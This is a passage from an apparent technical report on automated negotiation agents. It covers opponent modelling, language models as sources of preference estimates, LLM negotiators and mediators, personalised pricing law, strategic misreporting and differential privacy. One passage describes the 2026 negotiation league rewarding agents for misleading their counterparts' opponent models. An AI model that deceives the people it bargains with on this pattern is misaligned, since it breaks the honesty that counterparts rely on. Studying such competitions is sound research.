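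A preference model is useful only if the agent acts on it. The agent in these tests always proposed the package that the model rated best, but language-model negotiators may not. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model negotiators could accurately model a counterpart's preferences when told about them, but did not reliably get better outcomes.

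### Success without an opponent model

Agents that don't model their opponents have often done well. Baarslag and colleagues wrote that none of the top three agents in either the 2010 or the 2011 competition did so, although HardHeaded, which won in 2011, has the frequency model that did best under the time limit. The clearest example of an agent without such a model is MiCRO. It moves down its list of packages only when its counterpart makes new proposals, and otherwise repeats an earlier offer. It needs to know only which packages it prefers, not by how much.

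MiCRO finished 9th out of 19 in the 2022 competition and 2nd out of 15 in 2023. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* reports that MiCRO was the best of the 2022 entries in a later analysis that used a different standard. If every participant used MiCRO, no single participant could do better by switching to another of the submitted agents. By contrast, an agent can earn a high average score in a competition by getting a lot from weak opponents, even if it does badly against strong ones.

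The study extends MiCRO to negotiations between three parties. Each agent proposes a new package only when both of the others have proposed or accepted at least as many different packages as it has. In ten scenarios from the 2015 competition, the new version played against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, all of which model their opponents or use machine learning.

| Agent | Average score | Average score when it reached a deal | Share of talks ending in a deal |
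|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017) | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015) | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small enough to be due to chance. Scores also depended on the other two agents in the negotiation. Against two copies of AgreeableAgent2018, PonPoko scored 0.918 and MiCRO scored 0.861. Against one MiCRO and one PonPoko, AgreeableAgent2018 scored highest of the four agents, at 0.701, and a second MiCRO scored lowest, at 0.631. Three MiCRO agents negotiating with each other averaged 0.837, compared with 0.746 for three PonPoko agents.

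According to the paper that introduced MiCRO, the standard competition scenarios may be too simple to show the value of sophisticated opponent models. MiCRO is intended as a test of scenarios and other agents, not as a practical negotiator.

This is compatible with Baarslag and colleagues' finding that a good model improved the choice between packages of similar value when the concession tactic stayed the same. MiCRO uses a different concession tactic, which protects it from giving away more than its counterpart does. It doesn't need a model because it has time to work down its list.

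### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The task was harder in the 2025 Automated Negotiation League, part of ANAC, because one agent negotiated with several others in turn, without knowing their preferences, and its score depended on the combination of deals. Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag (2025), in *Automated Negotiation League 2025*, illustrate this with a woman who wants to meet two friends on different evenings. If she could meet only one, she would choose Tuesday. But her favorite combination is Monday and Wednesday, so she shouldn't offer Tuesday to the first friend she calls. A shop that changes one good at a time faces a similar problem when goods are valuable only in combination.

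SAC Agent and RUFL shared first place. SAC Agent, from the University of Tehran, used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. RUFL, from Rutgers University, estimated how each possible deal would affect later ones. It also calculated how much each of the counterpart's offers was worth to RUFL and fitted a curve to those values. The curve had two unknowns, how far the counterpart would eventually concede and how quickly. RUFL rejected every offer until the last moment, then proposed a package worth as much to itself as the curve predicted the counterpart would allow.

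RUFL's success shows that a model of how the counterpart concedes can be useful even if it doesn't reveal which issues the counterpart cares about. The model-based CWI shop also fits a curve to bids, but uses it to work out valuations. The shop couldn't use RUFL's timing, because it has no fixed deadline and loses customers while it waits.

The ranking changed considerably when only the twelve finalists played each other. ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) ranks ProbaBot, an entry from CWI, second in the qualifying round, but Florijn and colleagues list it eighth in the final. UfunATAgent, from Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, rose from 11th to third. An agent's rank in such a competition therefore only roughly predicts how it would do against other counterparts.

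Researchers have also begun to test language models in competitions. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues organised one in which participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025).

In 2026, the organisers of the Automated Negotiation League began rewarding agents for misleading their counterparts. Each agent earned points for its own result, and the two agents split one extra point according to how well each had misled the other's opponent model (ANL, 2026). An agent could no longer assume that its counterpart's offers reflected real preferences. Misleading offers are risky, however, because the counterpart may accept them.

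ChangAgent led the season leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) with 5,154 points, while AgentNexus_2.0 had 5,092 and the default agent had 1,245. The league ended on 20 August 2026, and its official final standings are separate from this leaderboard. The leaderboard gives each agent a single score, so it can't show whether the leaders made better deals or were better at hiding their preferences.

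## Language models as a source of knowledge about preferences

A new shop has no past negotiations to learn from, which is why the CWI shop treated its first customers so badly. A shop could instead start with a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text, including product reviews, complaints and price comparisons. The shop can therefore ask the model what a typical household would pay for television and get a plausible answer before it has sold anything.

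A rough estimate is often enough. Television costs the subscription shop €10, so the shop should propose it whether the model estimates its value to customers at €20 or €40. Live sport needs a more accurate estimate because it costs €55 and the average customer values it at €63. If the model estimated €50, the shop would wrongly expect a loss.

### From an answer to a prior

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use such answers to build a prior, a starting estimate that an agent revises as it watches a person choose. The method has three steps:

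1. The language model reads a description of the choice and, optionally, of the person. It replies with amounts of money, such as what a traveller would pay to save an hour.
2. A formula converts these amounts into the weights of a choice model. If an hour is worth 30 Swiss francs, each minute of travel counts as much as half a franc on the fare.
3. The method puts a bell curve of fixed width around each weight and updates it with Bayes' rule after every choice the person makes.

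Suppose a train journey costs 40 francs and takes two hours, while driving costs 60 francs and takes an hour and a half. With time at half a franc per minute, the train's total is 100 francs and the car's is 105. If costs have a standard deviation of 50 francs across the options, and the traveller has no other reason to prefer either, the central estimate of the probability that she takes the train is

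1 / (1 + e^(−5/50)) ≈ 52%

Arcanjo and colleagues ask a language model for valuations in money because the weights in a choice model have no natural unit, so the language model has nothing to compare them with. A shop that bargains could stop after this first step, because it only needs to subtract its costs from the valuations.

They tested the method on seven datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, using Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. Without data on a person's choices, the method predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior on every dataset. The largest improvements are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on both travel datasets. A prior fitted to a survey of several hundred other people was more accurate than the language model on all seven datasets. For trips in London, it was right 78% of the time,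 compared with 62% for the language model.

Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a company would have to survey to do as well as the language model. It would need about 6 to 40 people to match the model on a score that penalises confident mistakes. It would need at most about six to match the model's share of correct predictions, except for beer, where it would need about 65. A shop with thousands of past negotiations would therefore gain little from the model, but a shop with none could use it to avoid starting with random proposals.

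Giving the model details about the person made little difference to these figures on most datasets, so most of the benefit came from its knowledge of the choice itself. This suits a shop with anonymous customers, which has no such details to provide. But the tests used choices between fixed options and involved no bargaining.

### What the answers leave out

Unlike an estimated distribution, the prior from the language model includes no correlations. In the earlier example, an offer of €120 for the current bundle changed the expected result of adding sport from a gain of €5 to a loss of €1.10. Without correlations, the shop would still expect to gain €5.

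The shop could ask the language model how much people differ, but Arcanjo and colleagues found that the ranges it gave were far too narrow. On the dataset about Swiss travellers, they had to widen the ranges by a factor of about 16 before the agent learned from people's choices as fast as it did with a fixed width. Widened that much, a range of €24 to €26 for television would become €9 to €41. Asking the same question repeatedly did not help, because the answers varied due to randomness in the model's output, not differences between people.

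A shop could instead take averages from the language model and correlations from its own records. When Arcanjo and colleagues tried a similar combination, the agent learned faster on six of the seven datasets. But a shop with enough data to estimate correlations can also estimate averages. Averages from a survey of 25 people were already at least as good as the language model's on every dataset.

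It is also unclear whose preferences the answers describe. A survey has a known sample, whereas a model's training text comes from many countries and years, and some people write far more of it than others. Two of the datasets came from the same survey of car buyers, conducted in the United States and China. In the United States, the language model's prior improved on the uninformed one by both measures. In China, its top prediction was correct more often (44% against 36%), but its probabilities were less accurate than the uninformed prior's. Two countries are too few to explain the difference, but a shop should check the answers against its own customers before relying on them.

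Finally, a model can rank goods correctly but get the amounts wrong. Most of the other language models predicted about as accurately as Qwen3-32B, but Gemma-3-12B produced implausibly large sums. A model that doubles every valuation will still rank television above a landline, but a good that costs €10 and that customers value at €8 will appear to be worth €16, and the shop will propose it at a loss.

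### Turning remarks into evidence

Language models can also help an agent learn from what its counterpart says. The subscription customer from the earlier examples values the phone at only €15, while the average customer values it at €20. The shop proposed live sport before it tried dropping the phone, because it expected a gain of €8 from live sport and €5 from dropping the phone. Suppose she had mentioned that she rarely uses a landline, and the shop had lowered its estimate of what the phone is worth to her to €15. It would then have expected a gain of €10 from dropping the phone, and would have reached her best bundle two rounds sooner.

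Konishi and colleagues designed a way to make such adjustments. They extend the Bayesian method of Hindriks and Tykhonov, in which an agent keeps a list of hypotheses about its counterpart's preferences. GPT-4.1 reads each remark and records what it refers to and whether the speaker is for or against it. If the speaker calls an issue important, the probability of that remark under a given hypothesis is

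weight of that issue / sum of all the weights

The agent multiplies this by the probability of the speaker's offer under the same hypothesis, and updates as usual.

In the earlier example, the ward manager could not tell from a nurse's offer of two nights and two weekends which she cared about more. If the nurse adds that nights matter most to her, and she would say this with probability 2/3 if it were true and 1/3 if it were false, the manager's estimate that it is true rises from 50% to 67%. A remark can also correct a mistake. After the stubborn nurse offered two nights and no weekends, the manager put a 66% probability on the wrong hypothesis. If the nurse had said that weekends mattered most, this would have fallen to 49%.

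Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated negotiation over a sports facility, with six parties and five issues. Of the 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to everyone. Another 18 were acceptable to five parties, including the two that had a veto. All four versions in the table used GPT-4.1 to negotiate, and each ran 500 times. In the last three versions, every party estimated the others' preferences.

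| How the parties estimated preferences | All six agreed | At least five agreed | Leading party's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% | – |
| GPT-4.1 guessed the scores directly | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| Bayesian, from offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Bayesian, from offers and remarks | 62% | 89% | 159 |

Most of the improvement came from the Bayesian estimates, which can be made without the remarks. Adding the remarks raised the rate of full agreement by 6 points, only about twice the standard error of the difference, and slightly lowered the share of talks in which at least five parties agreed. When only the leading party made estimates, the remarks made almost no difference (46% against 45%).

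The direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the estimates from offers and remarks, yet they led to the fewest agreements. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful an estimate is. The test measured only whether a deal was acceptable to everyone, not how much the parties gained from it. The method also treats remarks as sincere, so its estimates can be wrong when a counterpart exaggerates.

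### Asking first, then calculating

*ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that negotiates over camping supplies and uses an optimiser for the arithmetic. Early in the talks, the agent asks what its partner needs most, and it later checks the answer against the partner's offers. If the answer is unclear, it assumes that the partner's priorities are the reverse of its own.

To make an offer, the agent judges whether its partner has become greedier or more generous. It then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find divisions of the supplies that maximise

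own score + (1 − λ) × partner's score

subject to a cap on its own score. In the tests, λ was about 0.9 against greedy partners and 0.3 with generous ones. The agent solves the problem with several values of λ and the cap. A language model then rates the candidates by how likely the partner is to accept them and how well they fit a negotiating tactic.

Suppose there are three packages each of food, water and firewood. A package of food is worth 5 points to the agent, water 4 and firewood 3. For its partner, food is worth 3, water 4 and firewood 5. If the cap is 23 points, the agent can reach it by taking all the food and two packages of water, which leaves the partner 19 points. It can also reach 23 with two packages of food, one of water and all the firewood, but then the partner gets only 11. Whenever λ is below 1, the optimiser prefers the first division. The trade-off strategy works on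 the same principle.

The result depends on the assumed priorities being right. If the partner also valued food most and firewood least, the first division would be worth only 13 points to the partner, not 19. Assuming opposite priorities is optimistic, since it always implies that a good trade exists.

Kwon and colleagues ran each version 100 times against a partner that used GPT-4o. ASTRA used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and newer models have since replaced both. They compared ASTRA with the same agent without its procedure for choosing offers, and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The totals below are sums of the two sides' average scores.

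| Agent | Own score when they agreed | Partner's score when they agreed | Total when they agreed | Total over all runs | Runs without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ASTRA | 24.31 | 14.50 | 38.81 | 34.20 | 16% |
| Without ASTRA | 20.75 | 16.83 | 37.58 | 36.48 | 4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 18.86 | 19.06 | 37.92 | 37.92 | 0% |

ASTRA's deals had the highest total for the two sides combined, but its partner got less than with either of the other agents. When failed talks are included, ASTRA had the lowest total, mainly because it walks away when its partner makes no concession for three turns. That rule is separate from the optimiser, so a shop could drop the rule and still use the optimiser.

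### Joint gains between language models

Many language-model negotiators have no separate estimator or optimiser, so their results depend heavily on the model. Zhu and colleagues had two copies of each model negotiate a job offer. Pairs of business students given the same task reached 87% of the largest possible joint gain. The researchers also tested each model with extra prompts that made it track the counterpart's likely preferences and plan each round. The table shows results for four of the 13 models, with the number of verified deals out of 20 in brackets.

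| Model | Alone | With the extra prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% (19) | 97% (19) |
| Grok-3 | 85% (19) | 96% (15) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% (19) | 90% (20) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% (20) | 86% (12) |

Without any help, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 found significantly more joint gain than the students. Six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, found significantly less. With the extra prompts, no model did significantly worse than the students.

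These averages leave out negotiations without a verified deal. If those count as zero, the extra prompts lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 75% to 52% and Grok-3's from 81% to 72%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 76% to 90%. Counting them as zero may be too harsh, because in some of them the two copies could have agreed but recorded the deal differently.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports much weaker results on 160 buying and selling tasks. Agents usually reached agreement, but Claude's deals were on or near the Pareto frontier in only 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%. The two studies used different tasks and measures. For example, a model that always achieved 80% of the possible joint gain would have a respectable average but would never come within 5% of the maximum.

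Models do better when their prompts include information about how the gains arise. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity of goods and a payment. As in the CWI shop, the payment only divides the gains, so the total depends on the quantity. The buyer had more information about demand, but the agents' prompts included the payoff formulas and the probabilities of different demand levels. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba agreed in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible gains, before counting the cost of delay.

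The most capable models achieved 98.9% and the least capable 91.0%. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, so a high joint total did not always benefit both sides. On average the agents took 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. If negotiations had a 2% risk of breaking off each round, that delay would reduce the gains by only about 3%. Liang and Xu show that language models can use population data well, but their agents did not have to supply that data themselves.

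An agent's results depend on its instructions as well as its model. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, every agent used GPT-4o-mini, so any systematic differences came from the participants' prompts. The scenarios included a rental agreement and a job offer with several terms. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports a total of more than 180,000 negotiations. A first analysis of about 120,000 found that agents with warm instructions created more joint value, mainly because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warmth had no significant effect on total value, while agents with dominant instructions created less.

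The winning prompt, NegoMate, had the agent prepare in writing before each negotiation, partly by assessing what the counterpart was likely to want. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value creation. The prompt contained many other instructions, so its ranking does not show how much the assessment contributed.

A long list of options can also make language models choose worse. *Magentic Marketplace* simulates a market in which agents buy for consumers and sell for businesses. Microsoft reports that in tests with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, GPT-5 came close to the best possible result for consumers when the search was perfect. But as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell for most models, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it dropped from 1,800 to 600. These results cover only the buyers' side, but they suggest that a shop shouldn't expect a language model to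 pick the best of 1,023 bundles from a list.

### Finding joint gains for people

A real customer has no payoff table, so a language model has to find out what she wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to trade and wrote their answers into the instructions for their personal agents. The agents then traded the employees' belongings with each other. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 and made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Participants were broadly satisfied, but their satisfaction doesn't measure how many better trades the agents missed.

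In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a language model as a mediator between people. Pairs of participants in an online experiment negotiated the sale of a web domain. After some of the pairs had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and drafted a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both sides accepted it.

Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). It kept the old price in 73 of the 75 and added terms such as a closing date or help with transferring the domain. Before the interviews, only 12 of these pairs had any terms besides the price. As in the CWI shop, the improvement came from changing the contents of the deal. Participants with the mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without one.

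Yang and Nyarko treat acceptance as a sign that the new agreements were Pareto improvements. Acceptance is reasonable evidence that people expected to be no worse off, but participants had no exact payoffs to check against. Some may have accepted harmless extra terms because a neutral adviser recommended them. The pairs without a mediator also had no interview, so the attention of being interviewed could by itself have raised satisfaction among the mediated pairs.

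Earlier software did much worse on a stricter test. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of a system called Inspire, in which 163 pairs had reached an inefficient deal. Only 52 pairs entered a second phase to look for a better one, and 21 found one (13% of the 163). Inspire relied on numerical preferences that people had entered before negotiating and could not revise, and the pairs had to reopen the talks themselves. GPT-4.1 removed both obstacles by asking about preferences after the deal and writing the new proposal. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because the 13% measures improvements in scored payoffs and the 87% measures acceptances.

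Reaching a binding agreement first also made it safer for the parties to be open about what they wanted. A buyer who urgently needs a domain has good reason to hide her deadline while the price is undecided, because the seller could demand more. Once they have a binding agreement to fall back on, she can reveal the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. The CWI shop, by contrast, looks for a better bundle while the price is still open, so a customer who tells it how much she wants television may pay more.

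## Division of the gain, misreporting and privacy

Even a customer who tells the shop nothing may pay more, because the shop can learn about her from her bids. To decide whether to suggest television, the shop estimates what she would pay for a bundle that includes it. It could use the same estimate to decide how much to charge her.

### Who gets the larger total

In the subscription example, the shop would sell internet, phone and television together for as little as €80, and the customer would pay as much as €130, so the gains from trade are €50.

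| Price | Customer's gain | Shop's gain | Compared with internet and phone at €85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | €50 | €0 | Better for her, worse for the shop |
| €95 | €35 | €15 | Better for her, the same for the shop |
| €105 | €25 | €25 | Better for both |
| €115 | €15 | €35 | The same for her, better for the shop |
| €130 | €0 | €50 | Worse for her, better for the shop |

At any price above €115, she would have been better off buying internet and phone for €85. But she may not have that choice, because the two sides were still haggling when the shop changed the bundle. The shop could protect her by keeping its last price for the old bundle open whenever it proposes a new bundle. This would help her only once that price had fallen below her €100 valuation, which takes six rounds if the shop concedes with δ = 0.03.

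Klos and colleagues put the division of the gains outside the scope of their research, but the tactics in their simulations favoured the customer. When both sides open with a gap of one half and concede at the same rate, her share of the gains is V/(V + S), which is always more than half. For the bundle with television, she gets 62%.

A shop that cares about profit could get more by conceding more slowly. The averages below count failed talks as zero and assume a 2% risk that talks break off in each round.

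| Shop's δ | Price | Rounds | Chance of a deal | Shop's average gain | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | €99 | 25 | 60% | €11.50 | €18.70 |
| 0.01 | €108 | 36 | 48% | €13.50 | €10.70 |

The slower shop earns €2 more on average, and the customer loses €8. Even with a better bundle, the shop therefore still has a reason to bargain in a way that wastes joint gains.

Population data can also help the shop choose whom to charge more. Take bundle c from the earlier example, which costs the shop €80 and which customers value at €110 on average. If the shop knew nothing else and could make only one final offer, its most profitable price would be about €108. Once a customer has offered €120 for bundle b, the same correlation that made c a good suggestion raises her expected valuation of c to about €125 and the most profitable price to about €116. Among customers like her,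 the higher price increases the shop's average profit from €23 to €25, but only 70% would buy, compared with 83% at €108.

The CWI shop did not use its estimates this way. Its asking price depended only on its own costs and the number of rounds.

### Personalised pricing

Sellers have a reason to use population data because, in the simulations, the informed shop closed more deals in fewer rounds. Somefun and colleagues also expect customised bundles to make customers more satisfied, which may lead them to buy more later. A shop that wants repeat customers has a reason to share the gains, since it earns more by keeping €25 from each of two sales than by keeping €45 from one and losing the customer. But the simulated customers never came back, so the experiments could not test any effect on repeat sales.

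Personalised prices can also allow extra sales. Suppose a bundle costs the shop €80, and two customers value it at €130 and €90. With one price for everybody, the shop makes the most profit by charging €130 and selling only to the first customer. With personalised prices, it can also sell to the second, for example at €85.

If the second customer values the bundle at €110 instead, the best single price is €110. Both customers buy, and the first keeps a gain of €20. A shop that knew both valuations could charge each customer their full valuation, taking that €20 without selling anything more. Whether personalised prices increase the total gain or just move money to the seller therefore depends on how customers' valuations differ.

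Critics object that shoppers lose bargaining power. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, quotes George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who argues that shoppers used to benefit from being essentially anonymous when a seller set the price. The CWI shop may not know a customer's name, but this anonymity does little to help her if the shop can estimate the most she would pay.

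Public evidence of how common the practice is is limited. Smalley reports that the New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said a major ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of showing shoppers lower prices in its car park than inside the store. In 2025, a reporter found higher prices for the same New York hotel rooms when his browser appeared to be in San Francisco than when it appeared to be in Phoenix. These cases suggest that some sellers use data about a buyer's situation, but they can't show what customers as a whole gain or lose. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices.

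In the EU, traders must tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making, according to Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026). *Making Personalised Prices Pro-Competitive and Pro-Consumers* (2020) gives the starting date as 28 May 2022. A proposed EU law would also ban some harmful personalised pricing when a trader knows that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In the United States, the FTC states that it cannot ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, but in August 2026 it proposed a policy of acting against sellers who hide it. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* lists the state rules. New York has required a notice since November 2025. Since October 2026, Maryland has barred large food retailers and food delivery services from using personal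 data to charge an individual more for tax-exempt food, with some exceptions. Restrictions in Connecticut and New Jersey begin in 2027. Chinese rules took effect on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation rules on internet platform pricing behaviour*. Under these rules, platforms and merchants may not base different prices for the same goods on willingness to pay unless they are adequately transparent, according to Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules*.

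It is unclear how such rules would apply to haggling. The FTC's concern is that consumers expect a listed price to be the same for everyone, but customers who are bargaining do not expect this. But Connecticut's definition of surveillance pricing covers personal data that a business collects through technology, which could include bids typed into a website. New Jersey's grocery law will allow discounts only if the seller publishes the criteria and applies them uniformly, so a haggled discount would probably not qualify.

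### Why customers may misreport

Klos and colleagues say that providing bids as data is "incentive compatible" for customers, because bidding gets them better prices. Economists usually reserve the term for procedures in which people do best by reporting their true valuations, which the CWI system gives customers no reason to do.

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which experimenters use to measure valuations, does reward honesty. The shop would ask the customer the most she would pay, then draw a price at random and sell to her at that price only if it was no higher than her answer. Her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she cannot gain by lying. But random prices lose sales. If she values a bundle at €130 and it costs the shop €80, a price drawn uniformly from €80 to €180 would be too high half the time.

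The stall rule gives the customer another reason to underbid. If she opens at €50 for internet and phone and raises her bid by only 50 cents, the shop will almost certainly propose another bundle. After the €4.76 rise in the earlier example, the chance was 55%. She can therefore get the shop to show her alternatives by pretending to be stuck.

She can also steer the search by bidding more for the bundles she likes. After her bid of €50.50, any bid above €60.50 for the bundle with television would pass the follow-up's test and move the search there. The customer in the earlier run bid €69, but a strategic customer could bid only €61. The shop would then record television as adding 50 cents to the gains from trade instead of the true €20, which would make its suggestions to later customers worse.

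This strategy fails if she bids too low. At €60 the shop gives up on the bundle, and she can't calculate how low she can go because she doesn't know the shop's costs. Steering does less harm to efficiency than it might seem, because the shop's asking price is a mark-up on its costs. A customer who wants the best deal will therefore usually avoid goods that cost the shop more than they are worth to her.

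A patient customer could reduce the shop's profit more, because the shop keeps lowering its price whatever she bids. After 100 rounds it would ask only €82 for the bundle with television, leaving itself €2 of the €50. But with a 2% risk of breaking off per round, she would do best to accept after about 23 rounds at about €100, which is hardly better than the ordinary time-dependent tactic. The risk might be much smaller for a software agent, which doesn't lose patience.

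Neither Klos and colleagues nor Somefun and colleagues tested a customer who exploits the stall rule. Somefun and colleagues conclude that their shop can learn preferences "irrespective of the negotiation strategy" customers use, but they tested only the time-dependent tactic and tit-for-tat. The 2026 Automated Negotiation League rewarded deception, but its agents did not face the CWI shop's stall rule.

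The shop could defend itself by holding its price steady until the customer raises her bid, or by limiting the number of proposals. Both measures would also hurt honest customers whose bids have stalled because the bundle is worth little to them, and these customers most need a different bundle.

### What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Better rules could reduce these problems, but Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem shows that no rule can remove them completely. The theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each knows their own valuation but only the probabilities of the other's possible valuations. The valuations are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Both care only about their expected net value.

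Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all of the following requirements when both sides act in their own interest:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Taking part is voluntary, so neither side expects to lose by it, whatever their valuation.
- The procedure needs no money from outside.

Suppose an outsider subsidizes the trade and asks both sides for their valuations. If the buyer's is higher, the outsider charges the buyer the seller's figure and pays the seller the buyer's figure. Neither can gain by lying, because neither one's report affects their own price. For internet and phone, the customer would pay €70 and the shop would receive €100, so the outsider would lose €30, which is the entire gain from trade. The outsider could charge both sides a fee for taking part, but the theorem implies that fees high enough to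 cover the losses would drive some people away.

In a standard example, the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €100. The best voluntary and self-financing procedure produces a sale only when the buyer values the item at least €25 more than the seller does. It misses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gains, because the sales it misses are the least valuable.

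The CWI shop looks for a bundle that is better than the current one, which the theorem does not rule out. It does not claim to complete every worthwhile sale. A better bundle may even make a worthwhile sale less likely to fail. In the standard example, a buyer and seller who would gain €10 between them fail to trade, while a pair who would gain €30 succeed, so a shop that can raise the gain from €10 to €30 has a better chance of a sale.

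The theorem means that neither a better opponent model nor a different stall rule can guarantee efficient trade with self-interested customers. Even if the shop closes nearly every deal in the simulations, that does not contradict the theorem, because the simulated customers follow fixed formulas and never look for a profitable lie.

The theorem also doesn't apply when both sides know that a sale is worthwhile. If another copy of an article costs a news shop nothing and every reader values it at €1 or more, the shop can sell it to all of them at a fixed price of €1. The shop might still choose a higher price that earns more profit but loses some worthwhile sales.

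### Privacy without names

Somefun and colleagues write that their approach need not infringe customers' privacy because it uses only aggregate data. By keeping its records anonymous, the shop avoids the most obvious risk, a file on each named customer, but averages over only a few people can still reveal individual bids.

Suppose six customers raised their bids by an average of €12 when the shop added television, and a seventh customer brought the average to €13. Anyone who saw both averages could calculate that the seventh raised her bid by €19 (7 × 13 − 6 × 12). An employee who knew when she visited the shop could link this figure to her.

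The two learning methods carry different privacy risks. The memory-based method needs only a running average and a count for each pair of bundles, so the shop can delete the bids. The model-based method first estimates a separate set of valuations for each customer, with up to 41 numbers for six goods. If the shop keeps these sets, someone could identify a customer by matching a set to a payment record with the same time and price.

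The shop estimates the current customer's preferences while she bargains, even if it deletes everything afterwards. In the original news shop, the categories included religion and politics. A customer's bids could reveal her interest in them, and the population data could suggest interests she had not mentioned. Under New Jersey's grocery law, a seller that uses personal data to give a customer a permitted price difference will need her consent to use the data for anything else, which may include learning what to offer other customers.

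One remedy is to ignore an average until enough customers have contributed to it. If the memory-based shop required ten comparisons for each pair of bundles but had only seven on average, spread at random, it could use only about 17% of the pairs.

Another is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. The shop adds random noise to its averages so that replacing one customer with another changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If the shop limits each recorded rise to between €0 and €50, one customer can change an average of n rises by at most €50/n. The standard method then adds noise with a standard deviation of

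√2 × 50 / (n × ε)

With ε = 1 and seven comparisons, the noise is about €10, so a good that raises the gains from trade by €5 would appear to lower them about a quarter of the time. With 700 comparisons, the noise would be 10 cents, so large shops can use this protection with much less loss of accuracy than small ones. The guarantee weakens as a customer contributes to more averages. If she contributes to three, her overall ε is 3.

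The simulations give a rough upper limit on the loss from such noise. If the noise hid the population data completely, the shop would be left with random proposals, which scored about two thirds as high as the informed shop's.

Cryptographers have also developed secure computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The shop and the customer could use it to find the bundle with the highest gains from trade. This would not reduce efficiency if both entered their true valuations, but the customer would have to value up to 1,023 bundles in advance, and she could still lie about their value to her.

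The shop could keep the live estimate from its pricing software, as the CWI researchers did in their simulations, so that customers don't pay more because of it. The shop could still propose the same bundles, so this need not reduce the gains from trade. But it would give up some profit, and customers would need an outside auditor to confirm that the pricing software didn't use the estimate.
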